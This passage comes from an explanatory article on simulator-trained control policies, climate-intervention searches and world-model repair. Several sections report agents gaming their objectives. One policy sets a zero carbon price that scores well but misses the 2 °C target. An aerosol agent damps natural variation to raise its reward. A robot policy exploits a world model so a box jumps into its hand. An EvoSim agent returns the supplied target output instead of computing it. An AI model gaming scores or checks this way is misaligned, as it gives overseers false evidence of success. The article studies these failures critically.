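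Of these cases, this is probably the strongest real improvement over a conventional controller, because the effect is so large and the team measured the standard controller both before and after. However, it covers only one source of noise, and LIGO observes for months at a time. The policy's noise also varied somewhat over time, though the team judged the overall reduction a clear benefit for detecting signals. The team had also designed optimised linear controllers with similar predicted performance in simulation, but considered them unfit for the observatory, as these controllers reacted too aggressively and were unstable on their own.

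Much earlier, a policy trained in simulation had worked for days rather than minutes. In 2020, Google's Loon project published a controller that keeps stratospheric balloons near a chosen place by using the winds. *Seasonal Station-Keeping of Short Duration High Altitude Balloons using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls it the first use of deep reinforcement learning for this task, in simulation and in test flights over the Pacific. It reports that the balloons spent about 55% of their time within 50 km of the target, over flights lasting days and sometimes weeks. Success depends heavily on the season and region, so the 55% means little without a comparison to another controller, or to the simulator, in the same winds.

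### Measuring the transfer gap

The published trials differ greatly in size and in what their results can be compared with.

| Task | Real trials | Main comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Plasma shape, DIII-D | 11 shots in the second session's statistics | Target shape and position |
| Rotation, DIII-D (May 2026) | 1 shot | 30 simulated runs with the same pattern of targets |
| Rotation and temperature, DIII-D (November 2026) | 2 shots | Target profiles |
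| Plasma height, EXL-50U | More than 10 shots, 7 analysed in detail | Usual controller just before takeover |
| Rampdown, TCV | 9 shots | Recorded predictions for 4 shots, and 5 earlier rampdowns |
| Mirror alignment, LIGO | Well over an hour | Standard controller before and after |
| Balloon navigation | Flights of days to weeks | Share of time within 50 km |

An error measured against a target shows how well the policy worked. To find the transfer gap, engineers also need a simulated run to pair with each real one. Both runs should use the same frozen policy, targets and starting conditions, and the same disturbances where somebody recorded them. If e is the error in a run, the gap for that pair is

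g = e_real − e_sim.

Suppose the flask policy makes five real runs, and the engineer scores each one by its typical temperature error in °C.

| Run | Simulated error | Real error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Average | 0.9 | 1.5 | 0.6 |

The gaps have a standard deviation of 0.25 °C. For five pairs, the 95% confidence interval is 0.6 ± 2.78 × 0.25/√5, or roughly 0.3 to 0.9 °C. Ignoring the pairing would widen the interval to between 0.1 and 1.1 °C, because some starting conditions are harder than others in both the simulator and the laboratory. If the simulator includes random noise, each simulated figure should be the average of many runs.

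With only one real run, the engineer can't calculate such an interval, but can still simulate the run many times and report where the real result falls among the simulated ones. If it is worse than 29 of 30 simulated results, the simulator has probably missed something, but the size of the average gap remains unknown.

The score should come from the most trustworthy measurement available, even if it arrives after the run. If the policy's own thermometer reads 2 °C too low, the policy can hold the reading on target while the contents stay 2 °C too hot, and a score based on that thermometer would show no gap.

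To find the causes of a gap, the engineer can add one real feature at a time to the simulator and rerun the same policy each time. Replacing ideal readings with recorded sensor errors might raise the flask's simulated error from 0.9 to 1.3 °C, and then adding the measured delay might raise it to 1.4 °C. Sensor errors would then account for 0.4 of the 0.6 °C gap and the delay for another 0.1, leaving 0.1 unexplained. If the features interact, these shares can depend on the order in which they are added, so it is worth trying more than one order.

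A useful report gives the errors in simulation and on the real equipment as well as the gap between them, since a policy that performs equally badly in both has no gap. It also gives the worst run, the conditions tested, and every attempt, including runs that someone stopped or the fallback rescued. The number of attempts matters because ten takeovers without a failure are still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 26% per takeover. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 successes in a row.

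## Searching for climate policies and interventions without a real trial

Engineers at DIII-D could hand control to a new policy for half a second and then take it back, but no similar trial is possible with the climate. *A Test for Geoengineering?* argues that stratospheric geoengineering, which would cool the planet with reflective particles high in the atmosphere, cannot be tested without full deployment. A smaller release might give a measurable response within a decade, but weaker cooling is harder to distinguish from natural variation. A single country can try a carbon tax, but this reveals little about how a worldwide tax would affect the temperature.

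Researchers have partial substitutes for a trial. They can test the chosen plan in models that were not used in the search, and check outcomes the agent was not scored on, such as rainfall if it was scored only on temperature. They can also carry out only the first few years of a plan, measure the result and search again.

### Replaying learned behaviour in the original model

The easiest replay uses the model that was too slow for training the agent. In *Climate Surrogates for Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lassen, Agriesti and colleagues (2025) trained agents that represent countries. Every year from 2016 to 2050, each agent decides how much to cut emissions from energy, methane sources and land use, and how much to spend on protecting against climate damage. The climate model, CICERO-SCM, computes the average global temperature from emissions of 40 gases and pollutants.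 It is simple for a climate model but takes almost half a second per simulated year. Such training often needs ten million steps, which would take about eight weeks if run one after another.

The team therefore trained an emulator on 20,000 emission paths. Each path started from a middle-of-the-road scenario and raised or lowered the yearly growth of five emissions by up to 7.5%. These were carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and from land use, methane, nitrous oxide and sulphur dioxide. Because the emissions varied independently, the emulator was less likely to attribute carbon dioxide's warming to nitrous oxide, as the emulator by Clyne and colleagues had done. The best version uses the previous 65 years of emissions as input, and its typical error on paths outside its training data was about 0.0004 K. It made each step of the agents' training environment 137 times faster.

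Agents do not choose emissions at random, however. They could change emissions by at most 5% a year, and Lassen and colleagues expected this limit to keep emissions within the range of the training data. But yearly cuts add up, while random rises and falls largely cancel out. If every agent cut by the full 5% each year, emissions in 2050 would be 17% of the baseline. By a rough calculation, hardly any of the 20,000 paths would fall below a third of the baseline.

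In an important test of the emulators, the team replayed 1,000 emission paths that agents had produced during training, this time using CICERO-SCM. Some came from a simple game with four identical countries, in which cutting energy emissions was the only useful action. On these paths the best emulator's error was still about 0.0004 K, but another design's error rose to 0.0021 K, three times its error on ordinary test paths. The simple game was also small enough for the team to train agents in CICERO-SCM itself. These agents settled on the same behaviour as those trained in the emulator.

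A harder game had ten countries with different emissions, costs and damages. Training in CICERO-SCM was impractical for this game, so the replay was the main check. The best emulator's error was 0.0002 K. The team also used Kendall's τ to compare how the two models ranked the paths by temperature. This is the share of pairs that both models put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It was 0.997, so the models disagreed on the order of about 0.15% of pairs.

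This is good evidence that the emulator matches CICERO-SCM on the paths the agents explored. It is weaker evidence that the two models would agree on which of two similarly good climate policies is better, because the sample probably mixed early, poor attempts with later, better ones, which are easy to tell apart. Lassen and colleagues do not claim that training in either model would always produce the same policies.

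The replay also cannot reveal errors in CICERO-SCM. The emulator learned from only one version of that model, which used a fixed value for how strongly the planet warms. The agents' scores counted climate damage only up to 2065, so the agents had no incentive to avoid later damage.

### A carbon price of zero

In *GCAM-Gym* (Zhang, Tai and colleagues, October 2026), the choice of score matters as much as the choice of simulator. The paper compared seven ways of searching for a schedule of worldwide carbon prices, using GCAM, an integrated assessment model, which simulates the economy, energy and land use together with the climate. Each schedule sets a price from zero to $1,000 per tonne of carbon dioxide for each of seven five-year periods ending in 2060.

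The score for a period is a weighted sum of four penalties, so the best possible score is zero:

score = 0.40 × climate + 0.30 × cost + 0.15 × equity + 0.15 × price stability.

The climate term is −(T − 1.5)² when the temperature T is above 1.5 °C, and zero otherwise. The cost term is −10 times the carbon tax revenue as a share of economic output. A separate test, which doesn't affect the score, checks whether the temperature in 2060 is at or below 2 °C.

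The team repeated each search ten times. These are the results when the searches received their scores without delay:

| Search method | Schedules tried per search | Typical best score | Searches that met 2 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES (samples new schedules around the best so far) | 24 | −0.708 | 10 of 10 |
| Bayesian optimisation, started by a language model | 24 | −0.847 | 10 of 10 |
| Policy trained in a simplified stand-in | 5 | −0.850 | 0 of 10 |
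| Bayesian optimisation (predicts which schedule to try next) | 24 | −0.900 | 10 of 10 |
| Random search | 24 | −0.918 | 8 of 10 |
| Language model choosing each price in turn | 3 | −1.045 | 6 of 10 |
| Fixed schedules | 3 | −1.229 | 0 of 10 |

The policy in the third row came from reinforcement learning. The team trained ten versions of it in a simplified stand-in for GCAM, then ran them in GCAM without further learning. The trained versions set the carbon price to zero in all 150 runs across this setting and two others. The temperature reached 2.256 °C every time, but the score was still better than random search's.

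The score's weights help to explain this. At 2.256 °C, the climate penalty in the last period is 0.40 × 0.756², or about 0.23. At exactly 2 °C it is 0.10, and the score gives no extra credit for meeting the target, so meeting it improves that period's score by only 0.13. Each 1% of output collected in carbon tax lowers the score by 0.03, so a tax that raised 4.3% of output in one period would cancel the gain.

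Even so, CMA-ES found schedules that scored better on the benchmark than a price of zero and also met the target. The stand-in's errors may have misled the policy, or 30,000 steps of practice may have been too few. It is unclear which, because Zhang and colleagues do not report how other schedules would have scored in the stand-in.

The cost term is also flawed because it treats tax revenue as a loss, although a government can return the money to its citizens. A price high enough to push net emissions to zero would raise no revenue, so it would appear to cost nothing, however much industry had spent on cutting emissions. The equity term measures how much emissions per person differ among five world regions, but not who pays for the cuts. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge these limits and call the measures proxies.

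### An impossible temperature

One schedule from Bayesian optimisation ended with a temperature of −0.66 °C in 2060 and carbon dioxide at 114 parts per million, less than half the pre-industrial level. The cause was a defect in the software that ran GCAM. A routine that checked the accuracy of each solution also altered the simulation. When the team reran the same schedule without that routine, the temperature was 1.96 °C and carbon dioxide was 468 parts per million. The team does not treat the second result as correct either, because the rerun had no working accuracy check.

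The false reading of −0.66 °C improved the schedule's score because it made the climate penalty in the last period zero, whereas at 1.96 °C the penalty would have been about 0.09. An agent that keeps building on its best results could be drawn towards such a defect, which would be model exploitation. The paper shows that a defect distorted at least one good-looking result, but not that any method's search was drawn towards it. Zhang and colleagues say the defect's effect on the ranking of the methods remains unresolved.

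Rescoring the winners in a repaired simulator would not settle the ranking. Most of the methods chose each new schedule based on earlier scores, so different scores would have led them to different schedules. The team concludes that the searches need to run again from the start. The defect's effect also varied widely between schedules. With a zero price, removing the routine changed the result only from 2.256 to 2.291 °C, so a test on that schedule alone would have made the defect look trivial.

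A range check would have flagged the worst result. The benchmark's declared ranges are 0 to 10 °C for temperature and 300 to 1,500 parts per million for carbon dioxide, but the software did not stop runs that went outside them. A later audit found that 57 of the 2,493 finished runs had at least one value outside its declared range. A range check would not catch subtler errors. One fixed schedule with a positive carbon price ended at 2.415 °C, which is within the range but warmer than with no carbon price. The extra warming could be partly real, because burning less coal also removes pollution that reflects sunlight, but it could equally be another result of the defect.

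### From a proposal to experiments with aerosols

Geoengineering gives an agent a more direct influence on temperature than a carbon price does. In *Stratospheric Aerosol Injection as a Deep Reinforcement Learning Problem*, Schroeder de Witt and Hornigold (2019) proposed that an agent decide each year how much aerosol to release in each of 73 latitude bands. Simulating a year in the HadCM3 climate model took about 15 hours on one processor thread, so they planned to train the agent in an emulator and then check its policies in HadCM3 or other models. The paper is now mainly of historical interest because it reported no trained agent.

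Quan, Koll and colleagues (2025), in *Solar Geoengineering Strategies Based on Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent without an emulator. They used an older, coarse climate model and abruptly doubled its carbon dioxide. Every month the agent set the amount of aerosol at seven latitudes, and its reward fell as temperature and the balance of rainfall and evaporation moved away from present-day values. Its best result, after 34 practice runs of 30 simulated years each, was a total penalty of 99, compared with 124 for the best constant, uniform layer of aerosol.

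The team anticipated that the agent could cheat by damping the natural year-to-year variation in temperature and rainfall, because the reward was for staying close to the average. They used five-year averages in the reward to limit this. In one of the three tasks, the trained agent still scored slightly better than the present-day simulation, so it had suppressed some natural variation. The change was small, but judged by the score alone, it would have looked like an improvement.

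The study leaves out much of what would make a real deployment difficult. In its simulation, the ocean was a single layer with no currents, the particles kept a fixed size, and winds did not move them. The agent set the aerosol concentration directly, whereas a real operator could control only how much to release and where. Quan and colleagues also tested the policy only in the model they had trained it in.

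### Cooling the ocean eight days at a time

*Optimizing Geoengineering Interventions Using Differentiable Climate Models* (Dubey, Abbot and Chattopadhyay, September 2026) uses calculus to improve interventions. Its atmosphere model, JAX-GCM, is *differentiable*, which means the program can calculate how a small change in each input would change the result. One forward run and one backward pass through the calculation are enough to calculate how to adjust every input at once, whereas trial and error would need many runs.

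The team warmed the sea surface by 4 K everywhere, then searched for a pattern of ocean cooling that would return the air over land to its original temperature. The cooling came in five bands, centred on the equator and on latitudes 20° and 45° in each hemisphere. For each eight-day segment, the program started with a guess for the five amounts of cooling and adjusted it 15 times. It then applied the result, advanced the model by eight days and began again.

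The segments had to be short because weather is chaotic. Over long periods, a tiny change in the cooling alters every storm, so its calculated effect becomes useless as a guide. The team checked the calculation against pairs of runs with slightly more and slightly less cooling. At 14 days, the recommended adjustment typically pointed within 10° of the right direction. At 28 days, it was off by more than 40°, and for some bands it had the wrong sign.

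Land temperature approached its target within ten weeks, and in the final year of two-year runs the method removed 92.3% of the land warming. A search that looks only eight days ahead can succeed here because the sea temperature is an input, and once the sea is colder, the air over land cools within weeks. In reality the ocean would have to cool first, which takes far longer, so an eight-day search would miss most of each action's effect.

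### The same average with a drier equator

Dubey's team ran the search with two scores, both based on d, the remaining temperature error at each place on land. The simpler score used only the square of the average of d. The other added half the variance of d, which measures how unevenly the errors are spread. If half the land is 2 K too warm and the other half is 2 K too cold, the average error is zero and the first score is perfect, but the variance is 4, so the second score adds a penalty of 2.

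The two scores led to different plans:

| Band | Cooling when only the average counted | Cooling when the pattern counted |
|---|---|---|
| 45° N | 3.7 K | 5.4 K |
| 20° N | 3.6 K | 3.6 K |
| Equator | 4.4 K | 3.2 K |
| 20° S | 2.6 K | 3.3 K |
| 45° S | 1.6 K | 3.8 K |

The plan based on the average did slightly better on the main measure, removing 93.2% of the land warming. But it put its strongest cooling on the equator, beneath the belt of rising air that produces heavy tropical rain. The 4 K warming had made this belt too wet, and the plan made it too dry by a similar amount. The other plan's rainfall error at the equator was almost ten times smaller. Neither score included rainfall, so this difference could be found only by checking outcomes that weren't scored.

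Dubey and colleagues suggest that matching the pattern of land temperature may be enough to restore rainfall, but earlier simulations they cite give reason for doubt. In those simulations of aerosol injection, controlling the average temperature and two large-scale temperature differences did not restore rainfall until the researchers made rainfall an explicit goal. The simulations controlled temperature in less detail, but they included aerosols, which Dubey's model lacks.

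A check of this kind also becomes less informative the more researchers use it to choose between plans. If they try twenty scores and keep the plan with the most realistic rainfall, they have in effect optimised for rainfall. They then need to check the plan against another outcome that did not influence the choice, such as soil moisture or the strength of storms.

### Replaying the plan in two other models

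The team replayed the plan unchanged for one year in NeuralGCM and in LUCIE, a purely learned emulator. For comparison, they applied the same 4 K of cooling in every band. Each number below is the factor by which the plan reduced the mean squared error over land, so 1 means no improvement and higher is better.

| Model | Temperature, learned plan | Temperature, equal cooling | Rainfall, learned plan | Rainfall, equal cooling |
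|---|---|---|---|---|
| JAX-GCM | 25.3 | 16.9 | 7.2 | 5.2 |
| NeuralGCM | 21.8 | 10.7 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| LUCIE | 2.3 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 1.0 |

The learned plan beat equal cooling on both measures in all three models, which is the study's best evidence that the plan could be useful more widely. The size of the benefit carried over less well. In NeuralGCM, the improvement in rainfall fell from a factor of 7.2 to 2.0, so the typical error shrank by about 30% rather than 60%.

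Neither model is an ideal test. NeuralGCM has the same kind of physics core as JAX-GCM, so any mistake in that core could affect both. It also became unstable after about 14 months. LUCIE is more independent, but its land warmed by only 1.8 K in response to the warmer ocean, about half as much as in the other models, which is consistent with the failures of other learned emulators under warming. A good score in LUCIE is therefore weak evidence, as a bad one would have been.

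A plan can also work tolerably when replayed in a second model without being the best plan for that model. When the team searched directly in LUCIE, the best plan put the least cooling at 45° N, where the plan found in JAX-GCM had put the most. Dubey and colleagues cite a similar result for aerosols, where optimising for the same goals in two versions of one climate model gave substantially different strategies.

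All three models also share the study's largest omission, which is the cooling process itself. Each is given a colder sea and does not simulate the reflection of sunlight that would cool it or account for where the heat went. Real aerosols would grow, drift and fall out of the air, and would affect the land and atmosphere directly. The ocean would respond through its currents and deeper layers. It may not be possible to cool one band of ocean by 5.4 K and the next by 3.6 K. Dubey and colleagues therefore describe the work as a demonstration of the method rather than a deployable intervention.

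### Planning to revise

When models disagree and nobody knows which is right, planners can rely on them less. In *Advocating Feedback Control for Human-Earth System Applications*, Cavraro (2024) compares three integrated assessment models' simulations of the same middle-of-the-road scenario. Coal supplied 510 exajoules in one model, 431 in GCAM and 235 in the third. Cavraro proposes that planners compute a full sequence of actions, carry out only the first, measure what happens and then recompute the rest.

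Suppose planners want 1 °C of cooling, and their simulator predicts 0.25 °C for each unit of aerosol, but the true figure is 0.20 °C. They release four units and get 0.8 °C. A fixed plan would stay 0.2 °C short. If they instead revise the plan based on the observed shortfall, they add 0.2/0.25 = 0.8 units, which brings the cooling to 0.96 °C. The next revision brings it to 0.99 °C, even though the simulator still predicts 0.25 °C per unit.

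This works because the simulator predicts the direction of the effect correctly and the planners wait for the full effect before each revision. If they add aerosol while the ocean is still responding to the last dose, they will overshoot, as the flask's controller did when its thermometer readings arrived a minute late. But waiting is slow, and later revisions can't restore a lost ice sheet. Cavraro outlines the method and possible applications but reports no results from a model of the Earth.

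Starting late makes it harder to revise a policy cautiously. Quan's agent used a nearly constant amount of aerosol when it began as soon as carbon dioxide doubled. When it had to reverse existing warming, it began with about 50% more aerosol than it used later, to overcome the stored heat. This strategy was better under the reward, but it uses the largest dose when people would know least about its effects. Quan and colleagues warn that such a rapid start may be incompatible with testing the technology first.

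The benefits of a better plan may also be too small to detect. *Using optimization tools to explore stratospheric aerosol injection strategies* (Brody, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combined existing simulations of aerosol releases at seven latitudes to predict the effect of any mixture. It found mixtures that should outperform existing strategies, but at about 1 °C of cooling, many of the gains were no larger than natural variation or the likely error in the predictions. With only one Earth to observe, we might be unable to tell whether switching to the mixture predicted to be best had helped.

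### The case for searching

A search can find combinations that people have not tried. Earlier strategies for aerosol injection controlled at most three climate features at once. Brody and colleagues found a mixture that came close to holding five of them steady in their model: the average temperature, the temperature differences between hemispheres and between equator and poles, the position of the tropical rain belt, and September Arctic sea ice. Quan's agent improved both temperature and the balance of rainfall and evaporation, which earlier work with the same model had not done.

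Searches are also useful for rejecting ideas. Dubey's simpler score dried the equator in simulation, even though it looks reasonable. It is much better to learn this from a program than from a real trial. Governments will choose carbon prices whether or not anyone searches for good ones, and without a tested schedule they would often use one drawn up by hand. Every hand-written schedule in GCAM-Gym either failed to finish or missed the 2 °C target, but this is weak evidence against them because the software has faults.

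Computing power may soon be less of an obstacle to training agents directly in climate models. Quan and colleagues estimate that training one in a state-of-the-art model would take about two months on 2,000 processors. Training this way would remove the emulator's errors from the search, but not the climate model's own.

### Why agreement between models is not enough

The evidence on geoengineering comes mainly from climate models, according to the Royal Society briefing quoted in CleanTechnica's *Royal Society Report Geoengineering Is A Really Bad Idea* (2025). These are "a subset of the same models" used by the IPCC, the United Nations' climate science panel. Volcanic eruptions and sulphur from shipping provide some real-world support. But models that share equations, data and assumptions can share mistakes, so rerunning an intervention in ten of them is weaker evidence than ten independent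 tests would be.

Suppose each model's error in regional rainfall has a part common to all the models, typically 3%, and a part of its own, typically 4%. One model's total error is then typically 5%, since the squares add. Averaging ten models shrinks the separate parts to about 1.3% but does not reduce the common part, so the total is still 3.3%. The spread among the models reflects only the separate parts, so if researchers improved the models until they agreed perfectly, the common 3% would remain and the results would not show it.

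Testing a plan in more models protects against one model's peculiarities, but not against a weakness they all share. Evidence from outside the models would help, but volcanic eruptions cool the planet only briefly, and people would have to sustain the cooling for decades.

### Whose climate the score protects

Even with a perfect simulator, researchers would still have to choose what the agent should aim for. Suppose there are ten regions. One plan changes rainfall by 2% in all of them, while another changes it by 15% in one region and not at all in the rest. The average change is 2% for the first plan and 1.5% for the second, so the second plan would score better on the average even though one region bears all the harm. Schroeder de Witt and Hornigold proposed scoring each plan by its worst-affected location, which would reverse the choice. But that rule could reject a plan that helps billions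 of people because of its effect on an empty stretch of ocean. They mention weighting by population as a possible refinement.

Brody's team shows how such choices affect the best strategy. When temperature mattered most, the best strategy released most or all of the aerosol at the equator and at 60° north and south. When rainfall mattered most, it spread the releases over more latitudes, left the tropics warmer than the target and made the poles colder. The team notes that the best strategy depends on "who gets to decide what matters and what does not". In Lassen's game of ten countries, damage from warming counts a thousand times as much in one country's score as in another's. The researchers chose those numbers to make the game varied, but any real use would need numbers that governments could accept.

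Choosing how long to run the simulation is also a value judgement, though it looks like a technical decision. If a country stopped releasing aerosols while greenhouse gases remained high, the planet would warm rapidly. An agent that plans for ten years of uninterrupted releases, as in the 2019 proposal, does not account for the danger of stopping in the eleventh. The Royal Society's *Solar radiation modification* (2025) stresses that such techniques could only mask the effects of warming, so the releases would have to continue.

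Governments may also disagree about whether to act at all. Schroeder de Witt and Hornigold warned that a wealthy country could improve its own climate while disrupting the monsoon over India, which could lead to serious conflict. The Royal Society's *Solar radiation modification policy briefing summary* lists ethics, public perception, transparency and "serious and complex governance issues" among the matters to consider before any decision to deploy. A search could estimate what each country would gain or lose from a plan, but the countries would still have to negotiate whether to accept it.

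## Correcting the simulator with the agent's own experiments

Engineers can rerun a laboratory experiment, unlike an intervention in the climate. When a policy does worse on real equipment than it did in the simulator, the recording of that run contains clues to what the simulator got wrong, which engineers can use to correct it before the agent trains again.

Richard Sutton described an early form of this loop in 1991, in *Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning, and Reacting*. A Dyna agent acts, observes the result, and uses it to update a model of what its actions do. It also plans with that model, even though Sutton expected such models to be "ofttimes incorrect". Recent systems still follow this pattern, including two in Zong and colleagues' survey that improve a video world model and a policy together.

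Automatic updates usually adjust only what the model already contains. If a model has no variable for catalyst wear, more observations won't add one. A person or program first has to work out what kind of error the model has.

### From a failed run to a revised simulator

The recording should contain everything the simulator needs to repeat the run: each command and its time, the raw sensor readings, the starting amounts, and anything that changed between runs, such as a new batch of catalyst. It should also show how the equipment responded to each command, because otherwise an error caused by a stuck valve can look like one caused by a wrong equation in the simulator.

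To locate the mismatch, the engineer restarts the simulator from each recorded state, applies the recorded action, and subtracts the prediction from the next measurement to get the *residual*. Without the restarts, an error in the third minute would also spoil every later minute. The engineer then plots the residuals against time, temperature and the other variables to look for a pattern.

Suppose a policy holds the flask at 370 K, where the simulator uses a rate of k = 0.0020 per second, and the reaction takes much longer than predicted. The engineer finds the value of k that best fits each ten-minute interval and gets 0.0020, 0.0015, 0.0011 and 0.0008. If every interval had given 0.0015, calibrating k would fix the simulator. But the fitted value falls over time, so no single k works and the equation itself needs to change. With k = 0.0014, for example, the simulator predicts roughly the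 right amount of starting material after 40 minutes, but it predicts that 43% remains after the first ten, when the true figure is 30%.

The catalyst may be wearing out, or the reaction may need two molecules of the starting material to meet, which happens less often as the material runs out. One more run, with fresh catalyst and half as much starting material, can separate these explanations. The first few minutes would give the original 0.0020 if the catalyst was wearing out, and about half that if two molecules have to meet.

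A learned component needs a different check. If a network's residuals are large only where its training records were sparse, it needs more data from those conditions. If they are large even where records were plentiful, the network probably lacks an input, such as the catalyst's age. Yu and Inamura (2026), in *Self-Evolving Cognitive Framework via Causal World Modeling for Embodied Scientific Intelligence*, similarly distinguish adjusting a model's parameters from revising its structure. They argue that most continual-learning methods only adjust parameters, but their alternative is an untested conceptual framework.

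A revised equation with an extra constant will almost always fit the old runs better, so a better fit is weak evidence that the equation is right. The engineer should test it on held-out runs, including some from conditions where the old simulator worked well, since a repair at 370 K can spoil predictions at 350 K. Then the agent practises again in the revised simulator. One round is rarely enough, because the new policy will reach new states where the simulator may have other errors.

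### A box that jumped into a robot's hand

In February 2026, Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues published *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*, which describes running the cycle seven times to train a G1 humanoid robot to grasp a box by its flexible handle and lift it off a table. They recorded 16.5 hours of unstructured play on the real robot and trained a world model to predict the robot's camera images. They used a reward network to assess whether each image looked like part of a demonstration of the task.

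The policy trained only in the world model, and it found ways to get the box without grasping it. When it moved the hand into a lifting pose, the simulated box jumped into the hand. In another run, the hand stayed at a distance and the box slid towards it.

Amigo and colleagues then ran the exploiting policies on the real robot, where neither trick could work, and recorded the attempts. These policies collect useful data because they go straight to situations the world model gets wrong. Each of the seven rounds added between 11 minutes and an hour of recordings, for a total of 4.4 hours. After each round, the team trained the world model further on the original play data and everything collected since, and retrained the reward network from scratch. They also had people explore the simulated scene with a virtual-reality headset, note where the world model's predictions looked wrong, and record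 more real data there.

The final policy lifted the real box in 8 of 10 attempts. A policy that imitated demonstrations succeeded in 7. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, succeeded in only 1 after practising in the same world model as the final policy, so a good world model was clearly not sufficient. The main evidence for the repair is a set of simulated runs from before and after it, which show that the box stopped jumping and sliding. The runs are convincing evidence that the repair stopped those two tricks, but they don't show how much it contributed to the success rate.

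Running an exploit on purpose was reasonable here because the policy could turn each joint by only about 1° per step, and a hand that closes on air doesn't damage anything. Doing the same with a chemical reactor would be reckless if the simulator modeled the cooling incorrectly.

### Repairing a world model by comparing its predictions

Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026), in *RENEW*, propose a way to correct the simulator without new trials. A person judges which of two simulated steps is more realistic. The question has to be about realism because a person asked which of two runs through a maze was better might choose one that passes through a wall, since it reaches the goal sooner. That answer would reinforce the simulator's error.

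Suppose the world model assigns a probability of 0.6 to passing through the wall and 0.2 to stopping at it. RENEW converts these into the chance of choosing the realistic step, stopping, which is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.6), or 25%. When the person chooses that step, training adjusts the world model to raise that chance, which moves probability away from passing through the wall.

RENEW selects questions mostly about situations where the models in an ensemble disagree. In 10-by-10 mazes, 1,600 answers raised the share of correct predictions from 87.6% to 97.2%, compared with 93.2% when the situations were chosen at random. In the puzzle game Sokoban, 100,000 answers to RENEW's questions improved the model, while the same number of answers about random situations made it slightly worse.

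But each comparison carries little information. When Bhamidipaty and colleagues trained models from scratch on random comparisons, they needed about a million to reach about the same error as training on 1,000 recorded steps. A program that knew the true rules judged every comparison, so it is unknown how well the method would work with people, who make mistakes.

The method is meant for obvious errors, such as objects that pass through walls. A person could have rejected the jumping box at a glance and saved some of the robot's 4.4 hours, but could not have spotted a wrong energy barrier in a simulated flask.

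### EvoSim's revised battery equations

The robot and maze repairs both retrained a network. *EvoSim* (Song, Tao and colleagues, October 2026) instead describes a system of AI agents that revises physical equations. The agents propose explanations for the gap between predictions and measurements, change copies of the model, and run the copies in COMSOL, a commercial physics solver. Each revised model has to pass three checks in order: the intended change is active in the program, the solver finishes with finite results, and the predictions agree with the measurements.

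The main example is lithium plating. When a battery charges too fast, some lithium forms metal on the surface of the graphite electrode instead of entering it, which can shorten the battery's life and make it unsafe. EvoSim had to predict the onset of plating, defined as the state of charge at which permanently lost lithium reaches 0.05% of the graphite's capacity.

EvoSim used 20 archived measurements that Konz and colleagues published in 2023, and did not choose or run any battery experiments. The measurements cover two electrode thicknesses, three temperatures, and charging rates from 2C (a full charge in half an hour) to 6C (ten minutes). Song and colleagues used 14 of the conditions for training and kept 6 for validation.

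The starting equations had no reaction that produces metallic lithium, so EvoSim added one. But deposited metal can dissolve again, whereas the measured lithium loss only grows. EvoSim therefore added a running total of all the lithium deposited and assumed that 30% of it was lost permanently.

The errors of this version had a pattern. In the training conditions, the predicted onset tended to come too late at slow charging rates and too early at fast ones, by as much as 8.6 percentage points. As with the flask's four intervals, no single value could correct both. EvoSim replaced the 30% with a fraction that depends on the charging rate C:

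f = 0.22 × (C/4)^(−1.75).

The fraction falls from 74% at 2C to 11% at 6C. Song and colleagues explain that faster charging leaves less time for deposited lithium to become inactive. These are the errors on the six validation conditions, in percentage points of charge:

| Electrode and condition | Measured onset | Error with fixed 30% | Error with new formula | Error of Konz's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
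| Thin, 25 °C, 4C | 61.4% | +3.9 | +1.0 | −0.9 |
| Thin, 35 °C, 5C | 59.3% | +2.5 | +2.0 | +0.3 |
| Thin, 45 °C, 6C | 56.8% | +2.0 | +3.7 | +3.4 |
| Thick, 25 °C, 2C | 70.4% | +3.1 | −0.5 | −0.9 |
| Thick, 35 °C, 4C | 49.8% | +0.5 | +2.6 | −2.6 |
| Thick, 45 °C, 6C | 46.5% | −10.8 | −1.0 | −8.9 |
| Average size of error | | 3.79 | 1.79 | 2.82 |

The average error fell by half, to 1.79 points, but about four-fifths of the improvement came from the last condition. Over the other five, the average fell only from 2.4 to 2.0 points, and two of the predictions got worse. The human-built model did slightly better on those five, at 1.6 points, though Konz and colleagues had used all 20 conditions to develop it. The result at 2C is more encouraging for EvoSim, because none of the training conditions used charging that slow.

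The new formula is only partly based on physics. Charging time alone would give an exponent of 1, and Song and colleagues acknowledge that 1.75 also reflects effects they could not separate. Below about 1.7C the formula would give a fraction above 100%, so the program has to cap it. The two versions also used different constants for the speed of the plating reaction, so the formula may not account for the whole gain. Because the measurements were public and EvoSim searched the web for data, a new experiment would be a stricter test.

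### Saving the methods that worked

EvoSim also saves the procedures behind its successful corrections, including the steps, the checks and the conditions in which they apply. To test whether these procedures help with later work, Song and colleagues compared 45 pairs of runs on 11 modelling tasks, where only one run in each pair had the saved procedures.

Without the procedures, 33 of the 45 runs (73.3%) had a failure in the model's physics, such as a missing process or equations that could not reproduce the measured behaviour, compared with 21 (46.7%) with them. The procedures helped in 15 pairs of runs and hurt in 3, a split that would rarely occur by chance. These figures cover all 11 tasks and are separate from the accuracy of the plating model. People assigned the failure labels, which leaves some room for judgement.

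Another comparison shows why EvoSim checks the program before its accuracy. The task was to predict a battery's voltage during driving. An agent with no earlier records got stuck at a typical error of 89.5 millivolts. From its fourth attempt to its twelfth, it returned a target output supplied with the task instead of calculating the voltage, and the implementation check rejected each of these attempts.

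An agent with a summary of earlier attempts did no better, at 89.4 millivolts, while one with a saved procedure reached 22.0 millivolts on its second attempt. But the procedure came from earlier work on the same voltage model and included the exact update rule the agent needed. The result is good evidence for keeping precise records but weaker evidence that EvoSim has become better at solving unfamiliar problems, and each agent ran only once.

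### Choosing the next experiment

An agent in a laboratory can choose what to measure next, and a good choice can save many runs. One way to compare experiments is by their *expected information gain*, the amount by which each should reduce uncertainty on average. If p is the probability of each possible explanation, the uncertainty in bits is

H = −Σ p·log₂ p.

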